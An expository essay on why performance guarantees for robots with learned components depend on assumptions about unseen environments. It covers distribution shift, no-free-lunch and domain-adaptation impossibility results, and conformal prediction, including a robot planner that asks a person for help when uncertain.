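# Performance guarantees for robots in unseen conditions: why they need assumptions, and which assumptions engineers accept

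## What a performance guarantee promises, and what can change after training

Many robots contain components that engineers fit to data instead of programming by hand. Such a component may find pedestrians in a camera image, or it may be the robot's whole policy, the rule that turns sensor readings into the next action. A performance guarantee for such a robot is a proved statement that its performance meets a stated level, always or with a stated probability, whenever a list of assumptions holds. Most of these assumptions concern the environment, a word that Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, use for any factor external to the robot, such as obstacles, gusts of wind or the object a gripper has to pick up. Robots meet environments that their training data do not contain, and it is not obvious what anyone can prove about their performance in such environments.

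A simulated aircraft shows the problem on a small scale. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, had it taxi down a runway at constant speed, guided by a camera. A neural network estimates two numbers from the images: the distance from the centreline and the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway. A separate controller takes the two estimates and steers. The network had learned from 40,000 labelled images, all of them from clear mornings. In each of 20 simulated runs the weather starts clear, and the estimates are good enough to steer by. After 20 seconds it begins to rain. The estimates degrade at once, and all 20 runs end off the runway. (The demonstration is the prelude to a controller that stops the aircraft in time, which belongs to a later section.)

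Training data are pairs of an input x and a correct output y. For the runway network, x is an image and y is the aircraft's true position. The model is a function with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them to make the loss small. The loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct ones, averaged over the training data. The training distribution describes how likely different situations are while engineers collect the data, and the test distribution describes this for the period after deployment. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift. The runway network's training distribution included no rainy images, so the network could have returned any estimate for them without increasing its training loss. Engineers call such inputs out-of-distribution, or OOD, although Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution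 Data in Robotics* that the field has no agreed definition of the term.

Twenty runs with one network in one simulator show only that such failures exist. The performance of newer, more general robot policies also drops, though less completely. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen of them on 8,000 pairs of simulated manipulation runs. Both runs in a pair share the same actions up to a certain moment, then one continues undisturbed while the other receives a single change, such as a moved target or a shifted camera. Depending on the policy, the change lowered success rates by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points and made 20.8% to 56.1% of otherwise successful runs fail. New lighting generally did less harm than a moved target, but sensor noise cut one policy's success rate from 43.4% to 0.3%.

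### Four kinds of promise

Results called "guarantees" can promise quite different things. The strongest promise is that the robot is always safe. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, write it as a set of constraints that must hold at every time step. For the aircraft, the constraint is that it stays less than six metres from the centreline in every run that the assumptions allow. This promise suits cases where a single violation would be catastrophic, but according to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), it requires an accurate model and a tolerance for conservative behaviour.

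A weaker promise is safety with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the risk the engineers are prepared to accept. Sinha and colleagues define it for the aircraft over whole runs:

Prob(xₜ ∈ X and uₜ ∈ U for all t from 0 to the time limit) ≥ 1 − δ

Here xₜ is the state of the aircraft at time t, uₜ is the control input, and X and U are the sets of permitted states and inputs. An environment (the type of weather, its severity and when it sets in) is drawn at random once at the start of each run, and the probability is over these draws. With δ = 0.1, the guarantee allows one run in ten to end with the aircraft on the grass. If it rains in fewer than one run in ten, the aircraft could fail every time it rains and the guarantee would still hold.

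It also matters whether the probability applies to each time step or to a whole run. In Brunke and colleagues' version, each constraint holds with a stated probability at each time step. Suppose that probability is 99.9% and a run has 1,000 steps. If violations are independent, only about 37% of runs will have none. If violations are concentrated in a few runs, as many as 99.9% of runs will have none. The robot's buyer can't tell from the per-step probability alone which case applies.

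Another promise, the usual one in machine learning, is to be correct on average, meaning that the expected loss over inputs lies below some level. A runway network could have a small average error over all images and still be very inaccurate on the few that show snow. Majumdar and colleagues average over environments instead of single inputs, and bound the expected cost of running a policy in a new environment. If the cost is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, this average, unlike an average over images, is the probability that a run fails, which brings the promise close to the previous one.

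The last promise is relative: a new policy will do no worse than a reference policy, perhaps the one already installed, or no worse by more than a stated amount. This is attractive where the old policy has a long record that people are content with. But it sets no absolute level of performance, so if the old controller leaves the runway in rain, the new one may too.

All four guarantees are conditional. Brunke and colleagues say that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure in the problem's formulation. Each guarantee has the form "if these assumptions hold, then the performance is at least this good", and the proof doesn't show that the assumptions hold. A theorem that assumes a clear morning doesn't apply when it rains, so the aircraft may then do well or badly without contradicting it.

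### What can change

Sinha and colleagues (2022) distinguish shifts by which part of the relation between inputs and outputs changes. In a covariate shift, the frequency of inputs, p(x), changes, while p(y | x), the probability of each correct output given the input, stays the same. Their example is a delivery drone whose vision model learned from daytime pictures and now flies at night. In a label shift, the frequency of outputs, p(y), changes, while p(x | y) stays the same. This happens when a pedestrian detector is moved to a country with more people on the streets. Pedestrians look the same as before, but a detector that learned the old frequency will tend to report too few. In a concept shift, the underlying process changes. As the drone's motors wear, the same command produces less thrust, and a learned model of how the drone moves mispredicts situations it used to predict well.

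The rain on the runway comes closest to covariate shift. The correct label for a picture taken two metres left of the centreline is "two metres left" in any weather, at least while the markings remain visible. That did not help the aircraft, because the network had learned only an approximation to this relation, and only for clear images. An unchanged p(y | x) helps a model that has captured it for all inputs, but few models have.

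Concept shift is the harder case to fix with more varied training images. In the benchmark *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) rotated the frame in which a simulated arm executes its commands by 2 to 25 degrees, as happens when the calibration between camera and arm drifts. The image for any given arm position stays the same, but the correct command changes. Two of the policies they tested share an architecture, but only one had extra training on visual disturbances. When the camera was moved, the policy with extra training succeeded 79% of the time, against 59% for the other. When the frame was rotated, the extra training gave no advantage, with success rates of 66% with it and 67% without it.

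Some real changes fit more than one class. Remounting a camera, for example, produces unfamiliar images and also changes how positions in the image correspond to positions in the room. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), a comparison of six robot models, gives this changed geometry as the reason camera changes hurt performance much more than lighting changes do. The classes are still useful because a proof that covers one usually does not cover the others.

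The standard theory of learning assumes that test inputs are independent draws, but the images from one drive or flight are not independent. Sinha and colleagues (2022) note that a car's vision model typically trains on shuffled images from many trips in all sorts of weather, while on any particular trip the car will probably see only one sort of weather. Each trip is therefore a shift from the training data, even if the climate has not changed. The same average loss over images can have very different consequences for safety, depending on how the errors are spread across trips. Suppose a network is badly wrong on one image in a hundred. If the errors are scattered evenly, they may do little harm, because the next good estimate corrects the steering. If they are concentrated in one trip out of a hundred, the car's vision is badly wrong for that whole trip.

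A robot's inputs also depend on its earlier actions. An aircraft that has drifted towards the edge of the runway sees it from an angle that may be rare in the training data, which can make the next estimate worse and the drift larger. Sinha and colleagues (2022) describe a drone that learns how others in its airspace behave from data it gathers while flying slowly and cautiously. If it then uses what it has learned to fly aggressively, its own change in behaviour makes the others respond differently, and the learned model becomes dangerously inaccurate. Design choices can reduce such effects. In the tests by Cui and colleagues, a policy that outputs absolute target positions for the arm had a success rate of 96.8% with the rotated frame, against 97.6% undisturbed. They tentatively suggest that a fixed target lets the arm keep correcting the remaining error, whereas errors can accumulate in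 policies that command each movement relative to the last position.

### Where the claim comes from

Sinha and colleagues (2022) argue that designers cannot identify every aspect of the environment that affects the reliability of a learned component, and that provable safety for autonomous systems is therefore "virtually unattainable" without restrictive assumptions. They make this claim in a single sentence, while arguing that robots need monitoring as they run. They offer no proof, but cite *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017), which first appeared in 2016.

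Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry come from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs and circuits correct. A verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property to prove. It checks whether the property holds and, if it doesn't, usually gives an example of a failure. The environment model for a device driver is manageable because the driver interacts with everything else through a well-defined interface. Engineers can even include behaviour that never occurs in practice and still get a useful proof. A car in rush-hour traffic has no such interface. Seshia and colleagues think it may be impossible even to define precisely all the variables that matter, let alone all the ways they might behave. If the model lets surrounding cars do anything at all, some of them can always cause a crash, so the verifier reports many failures that would never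 happen on a real street. A model restricted enough to permit a proof risks leaving out behaviour that causes real accidents.

Sinha and colleagues (2022) rely on this result for more than it shows. Seshia and colleagues present environment modelling as a research challenge, and they propose meeting it with a system that works out which assumptions its safety depends on and checks them as it runs. A guarantee may also still be possible when the list of variables is incomplete, because an engineer can bound the effect of unlisted factors without naming them. For example, "The position estimate is never wrong by more than a metre" covers rain, snow, fog and conditions nobody has thought of. But this bound is itself a demanding assumption, and the 20 runs in the rain would have broken it. The argument from unlisted variables therefore makes the claim plausible but does not prove it. The next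 section gives a proof.

If assumptions are unavoidable, the dispute is about which ones to accept. Some researchers assume that new environments are drawn from the same distribution as the old ones. Control engineers have more often preferred to bound how far conditions can change and design for the worst case within that bound. Others hope that certain learned relations will still hold in places the robot has never been. Some assume almost nothing about the new conditions and accept a weaker guarantee in return. Still others stop relying on the learned component in the most critical situations, assuming that a safe fallback exists and that something will trigger it in time. They disagree about whether a robot can detect that its assumption has failed, how far testing can replace an assumption, and how to interpret the record of deployed machines.

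## Why no guarantee can hold in every environment

The proof is a mathematical version of an old problem in philosophy. In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies expecting unobserved things to resemble observed ones. Logic does not justify it, because a regularity could stop tomorrow without contradiction. Experience does not justify it either, because using past regularities to predict the future already assumes that the past is a guide to the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, compare the best-known impossibility results of machine learning to the part of Hume's argument about logic. These results show that, without some further assumption, no one can deduce anything about cases outside the data.

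### An example with eight inputs

Suppose a delivery robot has to decide whether the ground ahead is safe to cross. It has three sensors, and each gives a 0 or a 1: one for wet ground, one for dark ground and one for a slope. That makes 2³ = 8 possible inputs. The training data contain six of them with their correct answers, and in all six the ground was safe. The two missing inputs are wet, dark, level ground and wet, dark, sloping ground. (Sterkenburg and Grünwald use the same numbers in an example about bowls of oatmeal.)

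Assume for simplicity that the three readings fully determine the answer, so there is no noise. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label the eight inputs. Four of them agree with the training data, and these differ only on the unseen pair. The robot can also answer for that pair in four ways, whether it uses a neural network, a hand-written rule or a coin toss. The table shows how many of the robot's two answers are wrong for each combination. "Safe, unsafe" means that the level ground is safe and the sloping ground is not.

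| Robot's answers | Truth: safe, safe | Truth: safe, unsafe | Truth: unsafe, safe | Truth: unsafe, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe, unsafe | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Unsafe, safe | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Unsafe, unsafe | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every row adds up to four errors in eight answers, so every rule averages 50% error over the four labellings. Every row also contains a 2, so for each rule, at least one labelling that fits all the training data makes the rule wrong on both unseen inputs. The 50% average assumes that the four labellings have equal weight, but this worst case exists under any weighting.

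An engineer may well object that the bottom row is the sensible choice because wet, dark ground is often mud. This is a good reason, but it is an assumption about the environment that comes from the engineer's knowledge of mud, not from the six examples. Detecting that an input is new, which is itself difficult with real sensors, would not be enough either. The robot could then identify the input as one of the two missing ones, but it could not determine which column of the table it was in.

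### The general theorems

David Wolpert proved the general form of the 50% result in the 1990s. It applies to any finite set of inputs with two possible labels, when errors are counted only on inputs outside the training data. For every learning algorithm and every training set that leaves some inputs out, the expected error averaged over all possible true labellings is exactly 1/2.

The proof pairs each target that labels an unseen input "safe" with the one target that labels it "unsafe" and agrees everywhere else. Both targets produce the same training data, so the algorithm gives the same answer for both, which is right for one and wrong for the other. On every unseen input, the algorithm is therefore right for exactly half of the targets. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that this result also holds when labels are noisy, although it need not hold for other ways of scoring errors.

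*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) points out that cross-validation and anti-cross-validation perform equally well on unseen inputs when averaged over all targets. In cross-validation, a common way to choose between algorithms, engineers hold back part of the training data, test each algorithm on it and keep the one that does best. Anti-cross-validation uses the same test but keeps the one that does worst. The theorem covers both because each is a fixed way of getting from data to a rule, and is therefore a learning algorithm itself.

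Critics have mostly attacked the uniform average. Rao and colleagues pointed out in 1995 that if every labelling of the unseen inputs is equally likely, the labels of the seen inputs carry no information about the labels of the unseen ones. Learning is impossible by definition in such a world, so it is no surprise that all algorithms do equally badly there. Wolpert answers that he never claimed the world is like that and that he uses the uniform average to compare algorithms. He adds that anyone who defends cross-validation by saying that real problems are unevenly distributed must also explain why the distribution doesn't favour anti-cross-validation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden of proof is instead on Wolpert to justify assigning probabilities to targets at all, let alone equal ones.

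The dispute matters less for performance guarantees than it might seem, because one bad environment that the assumptions allow is enough to refute a guarantee. *Understanding Machine Learning*, a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David (2014), gives a theorem that fits this case and assigns no probabilities to targets. If the number of training examples is less than half the number of possible inputs, then for every learning algorithm there is a distribution of inputs, and a rule that labels all of them correctly, for which the algorithm has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

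The proof has four steps.

1. Choose 2m of the inputs, make them equally likely and give all the others probability zero. There are 2²ᵐ ways to label the chosen inputs.
2. A training set of m examples contains at most m of these inputs, so at least half of them remain unseen.
3. By the pairing argument, the average error on the unseen inputs, taken over all labellings, is 1/2. Since they make up at least half of the total, the average error over all 2m inputs is at least 1/4. An average can't be higher than every one of its terms, so under at least one labelling the algorithm's expected error is 1/4 or more.
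4. Let p be the probability, under that labelling, of drawing a training set that leads to an error of 1/8 or more. Errors never exceed 1, so the expected error is at most p + (1 − p)/8. For this to reach 1/4, p must be at least 1/7.

The condition on m is very easy to meet. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white pictures of ten by ten pixels, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and no training set will ever contain half of them. The problem on which the algorithm fails can still be solved by an algorithm that always outputs the right labelling for that problem, whatever the data, though that algorithm fails on other problems.

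Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, calls results like Wolpert's "measure-relative" and results like the textbook's "absolute". Under Wolpert's theorem, all algorithms are equal, but only for certain ways of weighting the targets. The textbook theorem needs no weighting and allows one algorithm to be better than another. Its proof averages over labellings only to show that a bad one exists. Belot studies methods that predict an endless sequence of zeros and ones, where a method succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes. Each method succeeds on a countable set of sequences and fails on an uncountable set, so failures vastly outnumber successes among the conceivable sequences. This does not show how often failures occur among the sequences that people actually encounter.

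The two theorems also count errors differently, since Wolpert excludes inputs that appear in the training data and the textbook includes them. The difference hardly matters with realistic inputs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald calculate that with 40 binary features, all combinations of them equally likely, and up to a million training examples, the two error rates differ on average by less than about one in a million.

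Both theorems are about labels, but the pairing argument also applies to robots that act. For example, two buildings might have identical lobbies from which a robot must take either the left or the right corridor. The left corridor ends in a staircase in the first building, and the right one does in the second. The robot's sensors give the same readings in both buildings until it is too late to turn back. If it goes left with probability p, it falls with probability p in the first building and 1 − p in the second, so in at least one of them it falls at least half the time. Training in other buildings will not help unless they reveal something about these two. The argument requires that no available action be good in both environments. It does not apply to a robot that may stop in the lobby, although a robot that stops there delivers nothing.

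This establishes the claim that Sinha and colleagues made in a single sentence. If a guarantee must cover both buildings, the guaranteed success rate cannot exceed 50%. Any proof of a higher rate must include an assumption that excludes one of the buildings or links them to the training data.

### Distribution shift

In the textbook theorem the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. A robot in new conditions does not even have that advantage, so the next question is what it would take to carry a good result from one distribution to another. The standard answer is a bound published by Ben-David and colleagues in 2010, which Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, restate along with many later variants. It applies to rules that sort inputs into two classes. For every rule h in a chosen class of rules,

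test error of h ≤ training-distribution error of h + ½d + λ

The second term, ½d, measures how far the inputs have shifted. Any two rules in the class disagree with some frequency on training inputs and some frequency on test inputs, and ½d is the largest gap between these two frequencies over all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, concerns the labels. It is the smallest sum of training-distribution error and test-distribution error that any single rule in the class achieves, so it is small only if some rule does well on both distributions.

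To derive the bound, let h* be the rule with the smallest sum of training and test errors. When h is wrong on a test input, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree. The test error of h is therefore at most the test error of h* plus the frequency with which they disagree on test inputs. That frequency is at most ½d higher than the frequency on training inputs. They can disagree on a training input only if at least one of them is wrong, so the frequency there is at most the sum of their training errors. The test error of h is therefore at most its training error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of the training and test errors of h*.

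Suppose a network judges whether an aircraft is left or right of the centreline, with 2% error on clear mornings. If ½d is 0.10 for slightly hazy mornings and λ is 0.03, the error in haze is at most 15%. In rain the bound is likely to be useless. Redko and colleagues explain that one can estimate d by training a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, and the better it separates them, the larger d is. Rainy and clear pictures are easy to separate, so for a flexible class of rules ½d would be close to 1, and the bound would allow any error up to 100%.

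An earlier version of the bound, from 2007, used the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. In general, nobody can estimate that quantity from a finite sample. The later d considers only events that the rules in the class can pick out, so it is never larger, and it can be estimated from unlabelled inputs alone if there are enough of them. Estimating d adds a term to the bound that depends on the VC dimension of the class, a measure of how many different labellings its rules can produce. For a VC dimension of 10, a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution and 95% confidence, the published formula adds about 7 percentage points.

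The bound suggests that transfer depends on keeping two quantities small. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010) that keeping only one of them small is not enough, even under pure covariate shift, where the correct labels stay the same. Two small examples, with a robot that has to recognise icy paths, show why.

In the first example, the robot measures temperature and humidity, but the class contains only rules of the form "icy if colder than t degrees". The robot spent its training winter in a dry region, at temperatures between −10 and 0 °C, and encountered no ice. It then moves to a humid region with the same temperatures. The correct label for each combination of temperature and humidity is the same everywhere, so this is covariate shift. The divergence d is zero because the rules use only temperature, and temperatures have not changed.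 But the paths in the new region may be icy every day, or never icy if someone salts them. Until someone labels a path there, the robot has the same data in both cases. If it calls a fraction q of the new paths icy, its error is 1 − q if they are all icy and q if none are, so in one of these cases it is wrong at least half the time. This is true of every learning method, including those that use humidity.

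The argument also covers methods that depend on random samples. Whatever data the robot collects, its error is at least 1/2 in one of the two cases. The probabilities of such an error in the two cases therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. This result is much worse than the textbook theorem's error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, and more training data would not improve it, because all the labels come from the wrong region.

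The second example keeps λ at zero but changes the inputs. The robot trains at 5 to 15 °C, again without meeting ice, and then works at −10 to 0 °C in equally dry air. The rule "icy if colder than 2 °C" is right in both seasons if the cold paths are always icy, and "icy if colder than −20 °C" is right in both if they never are. Either way the class contains a perfect rule, so λ is zero. The two rules agree on every training input and disagree on every test input, so ½d is 1 and the training data don't determine which rule is right. The robot is again wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

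If both quantities are small, the bound gives a guarantee. But λ depends on the test labels, which the robot does not have. In the first example, λ is 0 if the humid paths are never icy. If they are always icy, a rule that calls a fraction q of the paths icy has an error of q in training and 1 − q in the new region, so the two errors always sum to 1 and λ is 1. The robot's data are identical in both cases, so any estimate of λ from those data will be off by at least 0.5 in one of them.

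Later work has tightened other parts of the bound but has not removed λ. In *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Stavropoulos (2026) trains the rule towards a different objective, which removes the training-error term up to a small remainder but leaves the divergence and λ. He notes that λ is unavoidable in the worst case and that in general nobody can estimate it without test labels. He also warns that reweighting the training data to resemble the test inputs, a popular remedy, lowers the divergence but can raise λ by any amount without the engineer seeing the increase.

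Using a richer class of rules does not solve the problem either. If the class included rules about humidity, the divergence in the first example would jump from zero to its maximum, and the bound would correctly offer no guarantee. That would be less misleading, but the robot would still have no information about whether the paths are icy. A richer class also requires more data to estimate d reliably.

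In both examples, the old and new inputs do not overlap, and one could object that real shifts are rarely so complete. Redko and colleagues list later hardness results with additional assumptions, such as labels that change only gradually from one input to the next, or a limit on how much rarer any kind of input may be in training than in testing. Some of these are impossibility results, while others concern how much data a learner would need. The reliable solution is to collect labels in the new conditions. Redko and colleagues describe how the best weighting of old and new data changes as labels accumulate, until the old data do more harm than good. But the robot is then learning in the new conditions without an advance guarantee of its performance there.

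### Whether some assumptions are better than others

These theorems show that each algorithm fails in some conceivable environments, or that failures and successes balance out over all conceivable environments. They do not show that learning fails in the real world. The delivery robot's real surroundings correspond to one column of the table, where some rules are better than others. Wolpert wrote in 1996 that he was not claiming that all algorithms are equivalent in practice. A sceptic can still object that data cannot support a conclusion without an assumption, and that only more data could support the assumption. On this view, all assumptions may be equally arbitrary, and a guarantee that rests on one may be no better founded than a guarantee that rests on its opposite.

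Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the sceptic has misdescribed learning algorithms. The no-free-lunch theorems treat a learning algorithm as a function that takes data and returns a rule. Many standard algorithms also take a model, meaning a set of candidate rules chosen by the user. Empirical risk minimisation returns the candidate with the fewest errors on the training data. If there are N candidates and n independent training examples, its expected error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln N / 2n). With a million candidates and 10,000 examples, this is 2.6 percentage points. The opposite procedure, which picks the candidate with the most training errors, has an expected error within the same margin of the worst candidate's. So empirical risk minimisation has a justification that the opposite procedure lacks, whatever the model is.

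Sterkenburg and Grünwald reconcile this with Wolpert's theorem, under which the two procedures perform equally well on average, by examining what his average implies for the candidates. If all targets are equally likely, and there are enough data for the formula to be informative, the best and worst candidates will both have an error close to 1/2. The procedure that picks the best candidate then does almost no better than the one that picks the worst. It does much better once the set contains a good rule.

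The weakness of this reply is that it justifies the algorithm but not the model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that somebody still has to argue that the set of candidate rules contains a good one. They also concede that this argument will rest on further assumptions, which eventually leads back to Hume's problem of induction. That does not undermine a conditional guarantee. Two other difficulties matter more for robots. First, the formula assumes that training and test cases are independent draws from one distribution, and new conditions break that assumption. Second, it is hard to say what the model is for a deep neural network. A large network can represent almost any continuous function, so the set of candidates excludes very little. The network avoids fitting nonsense mostly because the training procedure tends to settle on certain solutions, and nobody has stated that tendency as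 an assumption that an engineer could inspect.

Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, adds that such guarantees give the probability, before the data arrive, that a procedure will produce a good rule. Strictly speaking, they do not give the probability that the particular rule it has produced is good. A related limit applies to what anyone can promise about a single case, as opposed to an average over cases.

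John Norton, a philosopher of science, argues in his "material theory of induction" that there are no universal rules for reasoning from observed to unobserved cases, and that each such inference is justified by facts about its own subject matter. Someone who has melted a few samples of bismuth at 271 °C may conclude that all bismuth melts at that temperature, because samples of a chemical element generally share their physical properties. The same inference about wax is bad, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. The two inferences have the same logical form, so form cannot be what makes the first one good. The philosopher Elliott Sober had earlier identified a related mistake in Hume. Even if every such inference needs some assumption, it does not follow that they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature.

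Critics of Norton ask where the licensing facts come from. People learned that samples of an element share their properties by inferring from samples they had examined to ones they had not, and that inference needed its own licence. Thomas Kelly has argued that Norton therefore replaces Hume's circle with an endless regress. Samir Okasha, who defends a similar view, finds the regress less worrying than the circle because no one ever has to rely on one enormous, untestable assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not think this settles the matter, and it probably doesn't settle the philosophical question.

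Despite this objection, the material view is useful to engineers because it lets them rank assumptions by how well supported they are. A limit on how far a robot of known mass can slide at a given speed relies on mechanics, which people have tested in an enormous range of conditions, and on a minimum surface friction, which engineers can measure. In the icy-path examples, the fact that water freezes at 0 °C rules out some labellings that the training data left open, although it does not establish whether the path is wet or has been salted. Engineers have no comparable body of facts for predicting a neural network's outputs on pictures of rain. "Friction is at least 0.1" and "the network is accurate in rain" are both assumptions, but the first has much better support, so a sceptic is wrong to call them equally arbitrary.

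Goldblum and colleagues (2023) give a more optimistic reply to the no-free-lunch theorem. They argue that real problems tend to have simple solutions and that neural networks tend to find simple solutions. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which for a set of labels is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Because there are few short programs, almost all conceivable labellings are complex, and fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. An average over all targets is therefore an average over what is practically random noise. Real data are more compressible, and Goldblum and colleagues found that even networks designed for images can compress the labels of data sets from unrelated fields. They also found that language models are more likely to generate simple sequences, even before training. If real problems and neural networks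 do share this bias towards simplicity, one general learning method can do well on a great many problems, and Wolpert's average is a poor guide to its performance on any of them.

This is a plausible explanation of why machine learning works so often, and it counts against the common lesson that every problem needs its own specially designed algorithm. But "real problems have simple solutions" is an assumption about the world, so the explanation does not provide a guarantee without assumptions. Wolpert had already made this point in 2020 about earlier attempts to refute his theorems using program length, which in his view simply rested on the assumption that some targets are more probable than others. Sterkenburg also points out that a rule's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and that for any rule that is short in one language, someone can design another language in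 which it is long. Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity can answer that switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount. But that amount may be large enough to reverse the order of two rules that fit the same modest data set.

Even if everyone agreed on the language, simplicity would be a poor basis for a safety guarantee. The simplest rule that fits the delivery robot's six examples is that the ground is always safe. A method that favors simple rules will choose this one, and such choices may work very well across many different problems. But if wet, dark ground is mud, the robot will still get stuck, and its training data contain no evidence of that danger.

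## Assuming that new environments are drawn like the training ones

Many statisticians prefer to assume that the new case comes from the same source as the cases already collected. They don't need to know what that source is like, so the assumption requires no knowledge of mud, ice or neural networks. Its precise form is exchangeability, which means that every order of the cases, including the new one, is equally likely. If the cases were shuffled, nobody could tell from the data which one had arrived last. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. Parcels that a robot takes one by one from a well-mixed bin are also exchangeable, although they are not independent, because each parcel it removes changes what is left.

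This assumption is enough for guarantees that hold for any model and any distribution, even with limited data. The best-known method is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed in the 1990s. It leaves the model unchanged and turns each prediction into a range or set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability.

### The rank argument

The simplest version is split conformal prediction, which *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) describes for numerical predictions. Engineers train the model on one part of their labelled data and keep the rest for calibration. For each calibration case, they compute a score for the model's error, such as the distance in metres between the estimated and true positions. They use these scores to choose a threshold q, and the robot then reports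 each estimate as "plus or minus q".

Suppose there are 99 calibration scores and the engineers accept an error rate of 10%. The new case also has a score, though nobody can compute it without the correct answer, so there are 100 in all. If there are no ties, exchangeability means the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has exactly a 90% probability of being among the 90 smallest, and in that case it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 known scores. If the engineers set q to that known score, the range will contain the correct answer with 90% probability, which ties can only raise. In general, for n scores and an error rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.

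Eight scores are too few for this error rate, because even the largest would cover the new score with a probability of only 8/9, or 88.9%. The formula gives 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there is no ninth score. The rule therefore sets q to infinity, and the range includes every possible answer. A ninth calibration case makes q finite, but q is then the largest score, so a single unusual case can determine it.

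The argument works for any model that the engineers fix before they calibrate. A bad model produces large scores and therefore wide ranges, but the ranges are still valid. The result does not conflict with the no-free-lunch theorems because it guarantees only that the set will contain the correct answer, not that the set will be small. If the labels "safe" and "unsafe" were assigned by fair coin tosses, a valid 90% set would have to contain both of them at least 80% of the time.

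Full conformal prediction avoids splitting the data. It tries each possible answer for the new case, retrains the model with that answer included, and keeps the answer if its score is not unusually large compared with the others. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, interpret this as a statistical test that keeps every answer for which the completed data set looks exchangeable. They also prove that, for any given distribution, a conformal method gives the smallest prediction sets on average among all methods that are valid for exchangeable data. Getting smaller sets requires stronger assumptions. However, the optimal score depends on the true distribution, so in practice engineers have to approximate it.

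The 90% in these guarantees is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases. Engineers usually calibrate only once, so their actual coverage, the share of new cases whose range contains the correct answer, may be lower. With 99 scores, there is a 1% chance that it is below about 82%. Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, cite a bound by Vovk for split conformal prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate exceeds the target α by no more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of scores. For 1,000 scores and δ = 0.01, this is 4.8 percentage points. Bian and Barber prove that full conformal prediction, which makes better use of the data, has no comparable guarantee without further assumptions about the data or the training algorithm. In the worst case, its ranges are almost always wrong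 for about 10% of data sets and almost always right for the rest.

### A robot that asks for help

A conformal set with several answers is awkward for a robot, which can do only one thing at a time. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) use such sets to decide when the robot should consult a person. In their system, KnowNo, a large language model plans the robot's next step. Someone might tell the robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The language model writes four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here" as a fifth, and the model gives each of the five a probability. To calibrate the system, each of 400 labelled cases is scored as 1 minus the probability of the correct option. These scores set the threshold for how probable an option must be for the robot to keep it. If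 one option remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The plan succeeds whenever the set contains the correct option, because either that option is the only one or the person picks it. The success rate is therefore at least the coverage rate. Ren and colleagues also allow for an unlucky calibration set. By their formula, to guarantee 85% success for 99% of calibration sets, engineers must set the threshold for about 89% coverage.

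Tasks with several steps are harder because each action affects what the robot sees next, so the steps are not exchangeable. The solution is to treat a whole task as one case and score it by the lowest probability the model gave the correct option at any step. The same threshold then works at every step. Labelling 400 such tasks took about four hours, compared with an hour and a half for 400 single steps.

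Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on an arm that sorted toy food and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. They compared it with a simpler rule that adds options, most probable first, until their combined probability passes a threshold. They tuned this threshold in simulation so that both methods would plan equally well.

| Robot and target | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Requests for help |
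|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting arm, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | none |
| Kitchen robot, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | none |

The plans met both targets, but the kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks, well below 85%. The proof covers the choice of the next step. It assumes that the robot can carry out the step, that the text the model receives describes the scene correctly, and that people answer correctly when asked. Dropping a cup can therefore lower the robot's completion rate without contradicting the theorem.

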